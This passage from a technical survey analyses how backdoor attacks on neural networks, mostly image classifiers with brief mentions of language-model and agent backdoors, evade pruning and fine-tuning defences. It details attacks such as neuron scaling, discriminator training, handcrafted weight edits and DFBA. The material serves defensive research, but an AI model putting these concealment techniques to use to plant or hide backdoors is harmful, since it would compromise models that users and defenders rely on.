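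Such starting points seem to be common even when the attacker does not look for them. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, Wei, Liu and Zha (2024) fine-tuned networks carrying four different backdoors. They used all the clean data they had so that a shortage of examples could not explain a failure. They then measured the error on clean and triggered inputs along the straight line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones, counting the attacker's label as correct for triggered inputs. Clean error fell, but triggered error stayed low for every attack except BadNets, so the other three backdoors still worked. When they continued along the line past the fine-tuned weights, ASR dropped substantially with little harm to clean performance.

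Wei and colleagues explain this by assuming that the original weights are a local minimum of the backdoor error, and they conclude that the error must rise with distance from those weights. But a local minimum guarantees only that the error does not fall nearby, and it could be flat in some directions. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the derivation. It suggests that fine-tuning often fails because it does not move the weights far enough, which is a different problem from being unable to reach the backdoor neurons.

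### Layers and architectures

Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer of each network. All three networks have fully connected layers after it, and the published tests do not show whether those layers contained neurons that were dormant on clean inputs. In the three-class example, A feeds directly into the class scores, but in a deeper network it might feed a later neuron that activates only when A's output is above 8. That neuron would be dormant on clean inputs, and a defender who pruned its layer might find it.

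All three networks were also convolutional and used ReLU, and Liu and colleagues caution that the defence might not carry over to other designs. Later evidence is mixed. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes a backdoor for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The attacker writes the backdoor into the weights using neurons that are not dormant on clean inputs. Fine-pruning reached its stopping point after deleting only 3.49% of the hidden neurons it considered, when accuracy had already fallen by 4.52 points. The 2018 defence could delete more than two-thirds of a layer before accuracy fell much. The comparison is loose, because the 2026 test pruned across all twelve blocks of a transformer and the 2018 test pruned a single convolutional layer, but it suggests that some networks can lose far fewer neurons before accuracy suffers.

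*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) covers spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses. The attacker only poisons data and keeps the labels correct. Pruning the neurons that fired least on clean inputs, up to a 4-point loss of accuracy, did not consistently reduce the ASR. The paper attributes this to the attacker never touching the weights, which forces the trigger to share neurons with clean inputs. That cannot be the whole reason, because an ordinary BadNets attacker can also poison only the data and still produce dormant backdoor neurons. The paper also predicts that fine-tuning after pruning would restore accuracy without removing the backdoor, but it did not test this. The prediction should be tested because fine-tuning more than halved the ASR of a backdoor in shared neurons in the 2018 traffic-sign experiment.

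In language models, how localised a backdoor is seems to depend on the behaviour it triggers. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested localisation by deleting attention heads, whole layers or individual weights. A backdoor that stopped the model from refusing requests was localised enough that removing larger components damaged it more than the model's general ability. A backdoor that changed sentiment was at least as widely distributed as general ability, and sometimes became stronger as the rest of the model degraded. *ToxScreen* did not select parts for deletion because they were dormant on clean inputs, so its results don't show whether the 2018 rule would find these backdoors.

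## Training the model so that triggered and clean activations look alike

The pruning-aware attack of Liu and colleagues does nothing to keep its backdoor neurons' activations steady when the trigger appears, so a defender who ranks neurons by their change in activation, as Wang and colleagues do, may still find them. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) presents two attacks that reduce this change. The targeted attack shrinks the activations of the neurons that the defender would prune. The general attack, called adversarial backdoor embedding, trains the classifier until a second network has difficulty distinguishing triggered activations from clean ones. Both attacks alter the training procedure, so they require a supply-chain attacker.

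### Scaling down the backdoor neurons

The targeted attack starts from the defender's ranking of neurons. Because the attacker knows the true trigger, they can more accurately identify the neurons that respond to it than a defender working from a reconstructed trigger. The attack then multiplies those neurons' activations by a factor $k$ well below one, while preserving the path that carries their signal to the output.

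Let $a_j(x)$ be the output of neuron $j$ on a clean image $x$, and let $x'$ be the same image with the trigger. If the attack turns $a_j$ into $k\,a_j$ on every image, the defender's score becomes

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big(k\,a_j(x')-k\,a_j(x)\big)=k\cdot\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big(a_j(x')-a_j(x)\big)=k\,s_j$$

The factor is the same for clean and triggered images, so it comes out of the sum. Shrinking the activations by $k$ also shrinks the score by $k$.

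In principle, this need not change the network's output. For any positive $k$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(kz)=k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $k$ multiplies its output by $k$. If the neuron's outgoing weight is then changed from $v$ to $v/k$, the next layer receives the same signal, since $(v/k)(k\,a_j)=v\,a_j$. Training may not arrive at this exact rescaling.

In the original four-neuron example, C's mean activation rose from 0 to 6.0 when the trigger appeared, while A's and B's each rose by 0.1. With $k=0.01$, C's difference falls to 0.06, so the defender deletes A and B first, although the network needs both for ordinary inputs. Any $k$ below 0.1/6.0, or 1/60, has this effect. At $k=0.02$, C's difference would be 0.12, and the defender would still delete C first.

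Whether the backdoor survives depends on when the defender stops pruning. A defender who limits the loss of accuracy stops at A or B, which leaves the backdoor in place. Wang and colleagues instead stop when the reconstructed trigger no longer works, so they would continue to C and remove the backdoor, but only after the network had lost its useful neurons.

The trick works because the score is an absolute difference. If the defender in this example divided each difference by the neuron's mean activation on triggered inputs, A would score 0.1/4.1, or about 0.02, and B about 0.06. C would score 1 with or without the scaling and would be pruned first. In a real network, however, such a ratio could also give high scores to nearly inactive neurons whose small outputs vary for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

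### Pruning the targeted version

Tan and Shokri tested the targeted attack on DenseNet, a convolutional network, trained on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. Pruning removed an ordinary backdoor from this network but lowered accuracy by about 8%. It failed to remove the targeted backdoor, and the attack success rate (ASR) rose as pruning removed the clean neurons.

One reason for such a rise is that pruning removes clean neurons that had been counteracting the backdoor. Suppose that on one triggered image, the clean neurons add 7 to the correct class's score and the backdoor neurons add 6 to the attacker's class, so the trigger fails. If pruning removes enough clean neurons to reduce the 7 to 5, the trigger succeeds.

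ASR may also rise because pruning has damaged the network. Xia, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization*, pruned networks with ordinary backdoors and sometimes saw ASR fall and then rise again. They suggest that backdoor training leaves a bias towards the target class, which takes over once pruning has badly damaged the network. Such a network assigns the target label to almost any image, with or without the trigger, so its ASR is high even if it no longer detects the trigger. Either cause leaves the defender without a usable model. To tell the two apart, one would have to count how often the pruned network gives the target label to clean images of other classes.

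Tan and Shokri excluded two other settings because pruning had already failed there against the ordinary backdoor. This is reasonable for measuring what the new design adds, since an attack cannot defeat a defence that already fails. But their evidence therefore comes from the networks where pruning worked best, and an attacker may sometimes not need the new design.

### Pruning rules that the scaling may not fool

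C's output on clean images was zero before the attack, so multiplying it by 0.01 leaves it at zero. Dormancy-based pruning therefore still deletes C and D first. This is the reverse of the 2018 attack, which is built to evade dormancy-based pruning but not the activation-difference rule.

A neuron could evade both rules at once. For example, one that outputs 4.0 on clean images and 4.1 on triggered ones would rank low on both lists. But the next layer would have to detect that 0.1 shift in an output that may vary much more between clean images. The attacker would probably have to combine small shifts from many neurons or accept more errors.

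Lipschitz-based pruning is harder to predict. Zheng and colleagues score a neuron by the size of its incoming weights. If the attack scales C through those weights, C's bound in the example falls from 5.0 to 0.05. The four bounds then have a mean of 0.6375 and a standard deviation of about 0.476, so the cutoff at $u=1$ is about 1.11. Only B, at 1.2, is above the cutoff, so the rule would delete a healthy neuron and keep C, the backdoor neuron.

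The next layer, however, now needs much larger weights on C. Zheng and colleagues score a convolutional neuron by arranging its weights in a matrix with one row for each input channel and taking the spectral norm, which is never smaller than the length of the longest row. Multiplying C's row by 100 therefore raises the neuron's score to at least 100 times the row's original length. Evading one rule thus makes the other harder to evade. In the example, $k$ must be below 1/60 to hide C from the activation-difference rule, and fully compensating in the next layer then multiplies the weights on C by more than 60.

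The Lipschitz rule should flag those weights if only one or two neurons take input from C, because their scores would stand out. If most of the layer takes input from C, all the scores rise together and few are outliers. The rule also scores only convolutional layers, so when C is in the last of these, it doesn't score the fully connected weights that C feeds into. Less than full compensation may also be enough if the original trigger signal was stronger than necessary. These are inferences from the formulas, and an experiment could contradict them.

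Exact rescaling should give the attacker no protection from sensitivity-based pruning, because Wu and Wang's disturbances are relative and shrink along with the parameters. In the earlier illustration, a 30% disturbance made a silent neuron output 0.34. After scaling by 0.01, the same disturbance produces 0.0034, which the next layer's enlarged weight restores to 0.34. Every disturbance, and every mask the defender might try, has the same effect on the network's output as it did before rescaling. A network that reached small activations by retraining could behave differently.

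### Training against a discriminator

The general attack does not single out particular neurons. It adds a discriminator, a second network that receives the classifier's hidden activations and tries to decide whether they came from a clean or a triggered image. Let $z_\theta(x)$ be the activations that a classifier with parameters $\theta$ produces for image $x$, let $D_\phi$ be the discriminator with parameters $\phi$, and let $b(x)$ be 1 if the image carries the trigger and 0 otherwise. The discriminator minimises its error in telling the two kinds apart:

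$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\ell_D\big(D_\phi(z_\theta(x)),\,b(x)\big)$$

The classifier has two aims. It minimises its own error on the clean and poisoned examples, and it tries to make the discriminator's error large:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)-\lambda\,\ell_D\big(D_\phi(z_\theta(x)),\,b(x)\big)\Big]$$

For triggered images, $y$ is the attacker's label, so the first term keeps the backdoor working. The second term has a minus sign so that the classifier's loss falls when the discriminator fails, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Training alternates between the two networks. If the classifier exploits a flaw in the current discriminator, the next round of discriminator training could correct it, so the classifier can keep fooling the discriminator only if the activations really are hard to separate.

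Triggered and clean activations cannot become completely alike, because the classifier must use them to give triggered images a different label. Suppose a classifier has perfect clean accuracy, an ASR of 100% and ten equally common classes. A discriminator could perform the same computation as the classifier's remaining layers and label an image "triggered" whenever the result is the target class. It would be right about every triggered image and 90% of clean ones, or 95% of all images if both kinds were equally common. Its only mistakes would be on clean images of the target class, so triggered images can be fully hidden only among those.

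Making triggered images produce activations like those of clean images from the target class is enough to fool some defences. Activation clustering, for example, takes the images that the model assigns to one class and checks whether their activations form two groups. The activation-difference rule is harder to fool because it compares triggered images with clean images of every class. Even if a backdoor imitated the target class perfectly, the neurons that normally recognise that class would still show a difference. This may help explain why Tan and Shokri's general attack needed 1,000 epochs of training to resist pruning, but only 30 to resist defences that filter data.

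They tested the resulting network, a VGG convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Pruning removed the backdoor only after accuracy had fallen to 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing. If the backdoor had used only the target class's neurons, deleting them should have caused errors on little more than that class, which makes up about a tenth of the test images. The much larger drop suggests that the network also used the backdoor's neurons to recognize other classes.

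No defender would accept a model with 20% accuracy, so the general attack defeats pruning in practice. It is still weaker against pruning than the targeted attack, since its ASR eventually fell, whereas the targeted attack's ASR rose. This difference is plausible because the targeted attack directly reduces the number the defender uses to rank neurons. The general attack's discriminator discourages any detectable difference between triggered and clean activations, including patterns across neurons that do not affect the ranking.

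### Matching several layers

A discriminator can hide only differences in the activations it receives. Xia and colleagues examined what happens in other layers when an attacker matches just the last hidden one, an approach they attribute to Tan and Shokri among others. Instead of a discriminator they used the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two groups of activations $X$ and $Y$:

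$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(X,Y)=\overline{\kappa(x,x')}+\overline{\kappa(y,y')}-2\,\overline{\kappa(x,y)}$$

Here $\kappa$ measures how similar two activations are, and the bars denote averages over all pairs. When the groups have the same distribution, members of different groups are on average as similar as members of the same group, so the distance is close to zero. Xia and colleagues computed this distance between triggered images and clean images of the target class and added it to the training loss.

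To judge the result, they ranked three distances from smallest to largest: between triggered and clean images of the target class, between two sets of clean images of that class, and between clean images of that class and of the nearest other class. A rank of 3 for the first distance means that triggered images lie further from the target class than the nearest other class does. A rank of 2 is practically the lowest attainable. The table gives this rank on CIFAR-10, averaged over four architectures, four triggers and three distance measures.

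| Training | Early layer | Middle layer | Last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 2.79 | 2.85 | 2.50 |
| Last hidden layer matched | 2.83 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| All three layers matched | 1.98 | 1.98 | 2.00 |

Matching only the last layer made triggered and clean activations in the early layer slightly easier to separate than before. On CIFAR-10, activation clustering on that layer still identified triggered images with an F1 score of 0.962, a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms. When Xia and colleagues matched all three layers, the score fell to between 0.55 and 0.65, depending on the layer. Half of the images in that test carried triggers, so labelling every image as triggered would have scored 0.67. With the extra concealment, average clean accuracy and ASR fell only slightly, from 90.7% to 90.2% and from 99.3% to 99.2% respectively.

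These results suggest that a defender whose pruning fails at one layer should try an earlier one. Xia and colleagues did not prune Tan and Shokri's networks, but they ran activation-difference pruning on their own models with all three layers matched. They used the real trigger, which ranks neurons more accurately than any reconstructed trigger could. Clean accuracy and ASR still tended to fall together. On a VGG network with a warping trigger the two curves almost overlapped, and on most of the face-image models both dropped quickly. This is closer to the result for Tan and Shokri's general attack than to that for their targeted attack, where ASR rose.

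Matching activations does not hide the trigger. When the trigger was a patch, Xia and colleagues could still reconstruct it from networks with all three layers matched. A defender may therefore learn that a model has a backdoor, and which class it targets, even when pruning cannot remove it.

These methods all require the attacker to control training. Xia and colleagues tried to get the same effect by poisoning alone, using a trigger tuned on a clean network to produce inconspicuous activations. They found this difficult because a newly trained model can learn the trigger in an easier, less concealed way. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) later pursued the same goal through data alone.

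### A retest with fine-pruning

*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared eight attacks on CIFAR-10, including the discriminator attack. Fine-pruning lowered the discriminator attack's ASR from 95.3% to 10.8%, and that of BadNets from 93.3% to 10.4%. In these tests, attacks that did not work at all had an ASR near 10%, so little of either backdoor can have remained. Fine-pruning did not harm clean accuracy. Two other attacks, which both optimise the model's internal response to the trigger, kept an ASR above 70% after fine-pruning.

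Pang and colleagues also measured how far clean and triggered images use different neurons. They took the most active neurons in the second-to-last layer for each kind of image and calculated the neuron-separation ratio,

$$1-\frac{|N_t\cap N_c|}{|N_t\cup N_c|}$$

where $N_t$ and $N_c$ are the sets for triggered and clean images. The ratio was 0.03 for a benign network, 0.59 for BadNets and 0.54 for the discriminator attack. Since the two sets are the same size, these values correspond to an overlap of about 98%, 58% and 63%. The discriminator had hardly moved the backdoor into shared neurons, which would explain why fine-pruning treated the two attacks alike.

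This does not refute Tan and Shokri's result. TrojanZoo retrains for 50 epochs by default, a twentieth of what Tan and Shokri used to resist pruning, and their defender ranked neurons by activation difference. The figures also don't show whether the deletions or the retraining removed the backdoor. The retest does establish that adding a discriminator to the loss is not enough by itself to protect a backdoor from fine-pruning. Pang and colleagues did not test the targeted version, for which the prediction about dormancy-based pruning is more definite.

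## Writing a backdoor into the weights and choosing where it sits

Training gives an attacker only indirect control over which neurons learn the trigger, even with a discriminator or a distance penalty in the loss. An attacker who has a finished model can instead change its weights directly and choose where the backdoor sits. Two published attacks put it in very different places. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, build the backdoor partly from convolutional filters that clean images also activate. Cao, Jia and colleagues, in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (DFBA), run it through a single neuron in each layer.

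### How a handcrafted backdoor carries the trigger signal

Some neurons in a network trained without a backdoor respond to arbitrary patterns in the input and have little effect on the output. If such a neuron reacts to the trigger, an attacker can amplify the reaction and connect it to the attacker's class. Hong and colleagues find candidates by silencing neurons one at a time and checking that accuracy holds on a small set of clean images. They then keep the candidates whose activations differ most between clean and triggered images.

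To measure this difference, they treat the two sets of activations as normal distributions with densities $p$ and $q$ and calculate

$$\text{separation}=1-\int \min\big(p(a),\,q(a)\big)\,da$$

The value is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap. If both have standard deviation $\sigma$ and their means differ by $d$, the integral equals $2\Phi(-d/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the means differ by one standard deviation, the overlap is 62%, so clean images would often activate a backdoor that relied on this neuron alone. At five standard deviations, the overlap is about 1%.

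A neuron's activations on clean and triggered images separate better when the neuron combines several inputs from the previous layer that carry the trigger signal and gives them more weight. Multiplying all of its weights by the same number does not help, because the gap between the two means and the spread grow by the same factor. Suppose 25 independent inputs each have a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger raises each by 1. Their sum rises by 25, but its standard deviation is only $\sqrt{25}=5$, so the sum shifts by five standard deviations. Hong and colleagues edit the weights layer by layer in this way until the two distributions barely overlap. They then strengthen the connections from the edited neurons to the target class, so that the trigger raises that class's score and clean images hardly affect it.

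### Active filters that the network can spare

A convolutional filter responds most strongly to image patches that resemble its weights. Hong and colleagues therefore write the trigger's pattern into part of an existing filter. In later layers, they instead write in the change that the trigger causes there.

The attackers also run dormancy-based pruning on the edited model. If pruning deletes an edited filter before accuracy has fallen to the limit, they edit a different filter and try again. This search rules out dormant filters, which fine-pruning removes on the assumption that they contain the backdoor.

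The 2018 attack used neurons that the clean task needed, whereas Hong and colleagues chose filters that the network can do without. They found that they could manipulate about 90% of the filters, one at a time, with an accuracy loss below 5%. A filter can thus be active on clean images and still be nearly unnecessary. A backdoor in such filters can survive pruning that removes the least active filters first, but pruning that starts with the filters that contribute least to accuracy might remove it early.

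In the fully connected layers, Hong and colleagues lower the biases of the edited neurons until the neurons produce almost no output on clean images. This "guard bias" is meant to protect the edited weights from fine-tuning, because dormant neurons receive no gradient, but it also exposes the neurons to pruning that removes dormant neurons. The attack therefore depends on the defender pruning only convolutional filters.

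### Fine-pruning the handcrafted models

Hong and colleagues applied fine-pruning to the last convolutional layer and measured ASR once clean accuracy had dropped by 5%. For comparison, they did the same to models that had learned the same kinds of trigger from poisoned data. The models classified images from either CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits.

| Dataset | Trigger | ASR after fine-pruning, poisoned model | ASR after fine-pruning, handcrafted model |
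|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Checkerboard | 69% | 96% |
| SVHN | Random pattern | 80% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | Square | 95% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Checkerboard | 93% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random pattern | 96% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10 | Watermark | 98% | 81% |

The handcrafted backdoors kept an attack success rate of at least 81% throughout. Their rate was 9 to 27 percentage points higher than that of the poisoned backdoors on SVHN, but 5 to 17 points lower on CIFAR-10.

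The CIFAR-10 half of the test is a poor measure of evasion because fine-pruning barely worked there against ordinary poisoning. It had some effect on SVHN, where, with the checkerboard trigger, it reduced the poisoned model's ASR from 96% to 69% and the handcrafted model's from 100% to 96%. This is evidence that the placement helps, but it comes from two triggers on one dataset.

The CIFAR-10 models may not have contained edited filters. In their main results, Hong and colleagues mark these models as products of a variant that leaves the convolutional filters unchanged and instead adjusts the trigger until it causes a large change at a chosen layer. If the fine-pruning test used the same models, the signal travelled through whichever filters happened to respond to the trigger, and nobody had screened those filters against pruning. Some could have been almost dormant on clean images, which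 would explain why the handcrafted backdoors lost more than the poisoned ones.

A later experiment by Cao and colleagues is relevant to the weakness in the fully connected layers. They put a handcrafted backdoor into a handwritten-digit classifier with one hidden layer of 32 neurons and no convolutional filters. When they pruned that layer by clean activation, the backdoor's ASR fell as they removed more neurons. But in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, they measured an ASR of 84% for the handcrafted attack after fine-pruning, which agrees with the original results.

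### A path of one neuron per layer

DFBA takes one neuron from every layer except the output layer and rewrites those neurons as a chain. The first acts as a switch. It ignores every pixel outside the area of the trigger, and the attacker designs the trigger to suit its weights: each trigger pixel takes its highest possible value where the weight is positive and its lowest where the weight is negative. The attacker then sets the bias so that a triggered image gives a small positive total $\lambda$. On any image $x$, the switch outputs

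$$s(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lambda-\sum_{n}|w_n(x_n-\delta_n)|\Big)$$

where the sum runs over the pixels in the trigger's area, $w_n$ are the weights and $\delta_n$ the trigger's pixel values. Because the trigger already uses the extreme values, any departure from it can only lower the total. The switch stays silent unless that corner of the image matches the trigger almost exactly.

Cao and colleagues calculate that a clean image activates the path with probability at most $3.13\times10^{-9}$ when $\lambda=1$, the trigger has sixteen pixels and the weights have size at least 1. This assumes that clean pixels are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Real pixels are neither, so the results on test images are more informative. Across ten combinations of network and dataset, every triggered image activated the path, and only one clean image did.

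Each later neuron in the chain takes input only from the one before it and multiplies that input by a factor $\gamma$. In a network of $L$ layers, a signal of size $\lambda\gamma^{L-1}$ arrives at the output, where it raises the target class's score and lowers all the others.

### What the proofs cover

Cao and colleagues describe the backdoor as "provably undetectable and unremovable" by various defences under mild assumptions, mainly that none of the defender's clean examples activates the path. The network then has the same outputs and input gradients on those examples as it would with the path deleted. A detection method that uses only these outputs or gradients cannot distinguish the two networks. Fine-tuning on the same examples should leave the path unchanged, because its neurons receive no gradient.

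None of the proofs covers pruning, and the first result suggests that pruning should work well. If the network produces the same outputs on clean images with and without the path, a defender can delete the path without losing accuracy on those images. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a defender could mitigate the attack by pruning neurons that have small outputs on clean data or large Lipschitz constants, and they propose adapted versions of the attack for both cases.

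### The 2025 retest

Xu and Koffas included DFBA in their comparison of attacks on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and the attack's default settings.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.99% | 100% |
| Fine-pruning | 86.85% | 0.03% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 88.96% | 9.55% |
| Lipschitz-based pruning | 88.96% | 9.57% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 88.96% | 0.90% |

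All four defences disabled the backdoor almost completely. Three of them lowered accuracy by the same 0.03 percentage points, or three of the 10,000 test images, as we would expect if each removed the path and little else.

This narrow path lacks the redundancy that Wang and colleagues found in an ordinary backdoor, so deleting any one of its neurons breaks it. The neurons are also inactive on clean images, so dormancy-based pruning removes them early.

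The switch's narrow margin also exposes it to sensitivity-based pruning. Suppose its weighted sum is 8.0 on a triggered image and its bias is −7.8, so that $\lambda$ is 0.2. A clean image with a weighted sum of 5.0 gives a total of −2.8, and the switch stays inactive. If Adversarial Neuron Pruning increases the weights by 30% and shrinks the bias by 30%, the same clean image's total becomes 6.5 − 5.46 = 1.04. That is about five times the signal that the trigger produces, and the rest of the chain amplifies it towards the target class. Few other neurons could reduce clean accuracy so much under a small disturbance, so the method is likely to mask this one.

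How easily Lipschitz-based pruning can detect the backdoor depends on the network's depth. A path neuron with a single weight $\gamma$ has a bound of $\gamma$. Amplifying a signal 500-fold in two steps would require a factor of about 22 per step, which should stand out, but doing it in seventeen steps would require only about 1.44 per step. Lipschitz-based pruning is therefore not guaranteed to catch DFBA in a deep network, although it did in the 18-layer network that Xu and Koffas tested.

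The success of Reconstructive Neuron Pruning is harder to explain. A neuron that does not activate on any clean image does not affect the clean error, so neither the unlearning step nor the recovery step should change its weights or its mask. Fine-tuning was also unexpectedly effective in the retest. It reduced DFBA's ASR to 10.10%, even though the proof implies that it should change nothing on the path.

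One possible explanation is batch normalisation, a standard component of ResNet-18 that shifts and rescales each channel's values before the ReLU. During retraining it uses the average and spread of the current batch, so a channel whose values are negative for every clean image can become positive for about half of them. The path would then be active on clean data, and the proof's assumption would fail. The proof covers layers that have only weights and biases. Small changes to the weights could also disable the switch. In the example above, lowering its weights by 3% without changing the bias gives a triggered image a total of −0.04.

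DFBA did survive two of the retraining repairs in the retest, with an ASR of 100%. Both repairs search for a trigger-like change to the input and then train the network to resist it. A silent path gives this search no gradient to follow, as expected from Cao and colleagues' proof about input gradients. However, its silence also makes the path an easy target for pruning.

### The adapted versions

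Xu and Koffas do not mention using the adapted versions, so their retest leaves open how well those versions resist pruning. To resist dormancy-based pruning, Cao and colleagues let clean images activate the path too, but make the trigger produce a much larger output. Liu and colleagues suggested this kind of encoding by strength in 2018. In the digit classifier with 32 hidden neurons, the adapted backdoor kept a high ASR at every level of pruning Cao and colleagues tried, up to 28% of the neurons, and after further fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, its ASR after fine-pruning was 100%.

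To survive Lipschitz-based pruning, the attack amplifies less in the middle layers and more in the output layer, which this pruning method leaves intact. On the digit data, this version kept a high attack success rate (ASR) across the whole range of cutoffs.

The fine-tuning proof no longer applies to the first adaptation, because it requires the path to be silent on clean data. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this for a similar change, in which they replace the path's zero weights with small random values so that clean images activate it. They report that the version built for fine-pruning still kept an ASR of 100% after 50 epochs of fine-tuning on the digit data, but the proof no longer guarantees this result. The second adaptation can keep the path silent, and the proofs then still apply, but dormancy-based pruning should still find the path. Their experiments do not include Adversarial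 Neuron Pruning or Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, so it is unknown whether either adaptation would withstand the two rules that look beyond activations and weight norms.

Pruning is also untested against a recent attack on AI agents. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) reuse neurons that have little effect on ordinary outputs. They note that this makes the neurons candidates for pruning, but they do not establish that pruning removes the backdoor.

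### What direct editing costs the attacker

Both image attacks require a supply-chain attacker, but they need much less data than poisoning. Hong and colleagues used 50 to 250 clean images from a similar source and did not need the original training set. Their poisoned models, by contrast, required altering 5% to 20% of the training data. DFBA uses no images, but without them the attacker cannot check the model's accuracy before handing it over.

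Overwriting working neurons can reduce clean accuracy. Hong and colleagues report losses of up to about three percentage points. In Cao and colleagues' own tests, DFBA lowered accuracy by 0.83 points in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and by 2.68 points in a larger network on ImageNet.

DFBA did less well in the retest, where its clean accuracy was 88.99%, compared with 92.74% to 95.23% for the eleven other existing attacks. Xu and Koffas do not give the model's accuracy before the edit, so part of the gap may come from a weaker starting model. Either way, a customer who knew what accuracy to expect from a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 could reasonably reject this model before checking it for a backdoor.

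## Spreading the trigger response and making it less sensitive to weight changes

DFBA's chain of single neurons fails as soon as a defender deletes one of them. An attacker who controls training can instead aim for a backdoor with no conspicuous neurons. *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces DFST, an attack that trains a model not to rely on simple features that single neurons can detect. Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, look for weights at which small changes barely affect the backdoor. Pruning was a secondary concern in both papers. DFST was designed mainly to evade scanners that check a model for backdoors, and the sequential method was designed mainly to survive fine-tuning.

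### Why poisoning alone leaves conspicuous neurons

DFST's trigger is a style that covers the whole image. The attacker trains an image-translation network, the trigger generator, on ordinary images and photographs of sunsets. The generator then makes any input look like it was taken at sunset. The pixel changes differ from image to image.

A model trained on such images may not learn the whole style, because it learns whichever feature most easily separates the poisoned images from the clean ones. In one of Cheng and colleagues' models, this feature was colour, and a simple filter that made images purplish also triggered the backdoor. They say that such easily learned features strongly affect a few neurons in the early layers, where a scanner can find them.

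### Controlled detoxification

After poisoning the model, the attacker compares each neuron's activation on a clean image $x$ with its activation on the triggered version $x'$. For a convolutional channel, this means adding up all the values in its map. Neuron $k$ counts as compromised if

$$a_k(x')-a_k(x)>\lambda\,\max_j a_j(x)\quad\text{and}\quad a_k(x')-a_k(x)>\gamma\,a_k(x)$$

where the maximum is over the neurons in the same layer, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are thresholds. The rise in activation must be large compared with both the layer's strongest clean activation and the neuron's own. In the original four-neuron example, the strongest clean activation is 4.0. C's rise of 6.0 meets the first condition for any $\lambda$ below 1.5, but the rises of 0.1 in A and B meet it only if $\lambda$ is below 0.025.

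Both conditions require an increase. If the trigger suppresses a neuron, as in one of the encodings that Liu and colleagues suggested in 2018, the neuron never counts as compromised and detoxification does not alter it.

The attacker then trains a small image-to-image network $G$, the feature injector, to reconstruct the feature that a compromised neuron detects. In outline, it minimises

$$-w_1\,a_k(G(x))+w_2\sum_{j\neq k}\big|a_j(G(x))-a_j(x)\big|-w_3\,\mathrm{SSIM}(x,G(x))-w_4\log p_t(G(x))$$

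Here $p_t$ is the probability the model assigns to the attacker's class, SSIM measures how similar two images look, and the $w$'s weight the terms. The altered image has to activate the compromised neuron without changing the activations of the other neurons in that layer, resemble the original image, and still produce the attacker's label. A successful injector produces a simple feature that activates the backdoor without the full trigger.

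The attacker adds the altered images to the training set with their correct labels and retrains the model. Since the sunset images keep the attacker's label, the model must learn some difference between the full style and the simple feature. It may learn another simple feature, so the attacker repeats the process until the injector fails or the attacker reaches a computing limit. In the example with the purplish filter, the injector found mainly colour filters in the first two rounds and something subtler in the third.

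The injector can only remove features that it can reproduce. Cheng and colleagues made it slightly simpler than the trigger generator. If it could reproduce the sunset style itself, training on its correctly labeled images would presumably remove the backdoor.

### Fewer compromised neurons, working in combination

Cheng and colleagues counted the compromised neurons in each hidden layer of a VGG network trained on GTSRB. The number fell with each round of detoxification, especially in the shallow layers. They also trained an injector on each compromised neuron separately to test whether that neuron alone could yield a feature about as effective as the real trigger. The number of neurons that could do so fell even faster. They report similar results for five other networks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

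They conclude that the remaining neurons tend to represent complex features jointly. For example, if a later neuron activates only when three earlier ones rise together, exciting just one of the three will not reveal the trigger.

The falling count does not show how many neurons carry the response. Cheng and colleagues describe detoxification as spreading the trigger over more neurons, each of which changes less. This is compatible with a lower count, because a neuron can drop below the thresholds and still contribute, but the count would also fall if fewer neurons were involved.

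Making backdoor neurons work in combination also does not guarantee that the backdoor will survive pruning. Suppose the trigger succeeds whenever these neurons add at least 5 to the score of the attacker's class. Three neurons that add 2 each can reach 5 only together, so an injector trained on any one of them would fail. But deleting any one of them reduces the total to 4 and disables the backdoor. Ten neurons that add 1 each must also work together, but the defender has to delete six to disable the backdoor. Detoxification penalises neurons that are sufficient on their own, but it does not reward a backdoor for still working after it loses neurons, which resistance to pruning requires.

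### From scanners to pruning

In the original tests, Neural Cleanse flagged none of the nine models. It flags a model when one class has an anomaly index above 2, meaning that the class's reconstructed trigger is unusually small, and the nine models scored between 1.31 and 1.92. Cheng and colleagues attribute the low scores to the trigger covering the whole image, which makes the reconstructed patch large. A scanner called ABS tests detoxification more directly, because it raises the activation of individual neurons and checks whether the model's output changes. It flagged five of the nine models before detoxification and none afterwards. A third scanner, which uses test patterns learned from other backdoored models, missed all three models that Cheng and colleagues tested it on.

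The backdoor also survived adversarial training, which retrains a model on inputs altered to cause mistakes. ASR stayed at 94.3% or higher, but it stayed at 99.2% or higher with an ordinary patch trigger, so detoxification does not explain the survival. Cheng and colleagues mention fine-pruning as related work but tested no pruning defence. Their scanner results are weak evidence about pruning, because a defender can prune a model without first detecting a backdoor.

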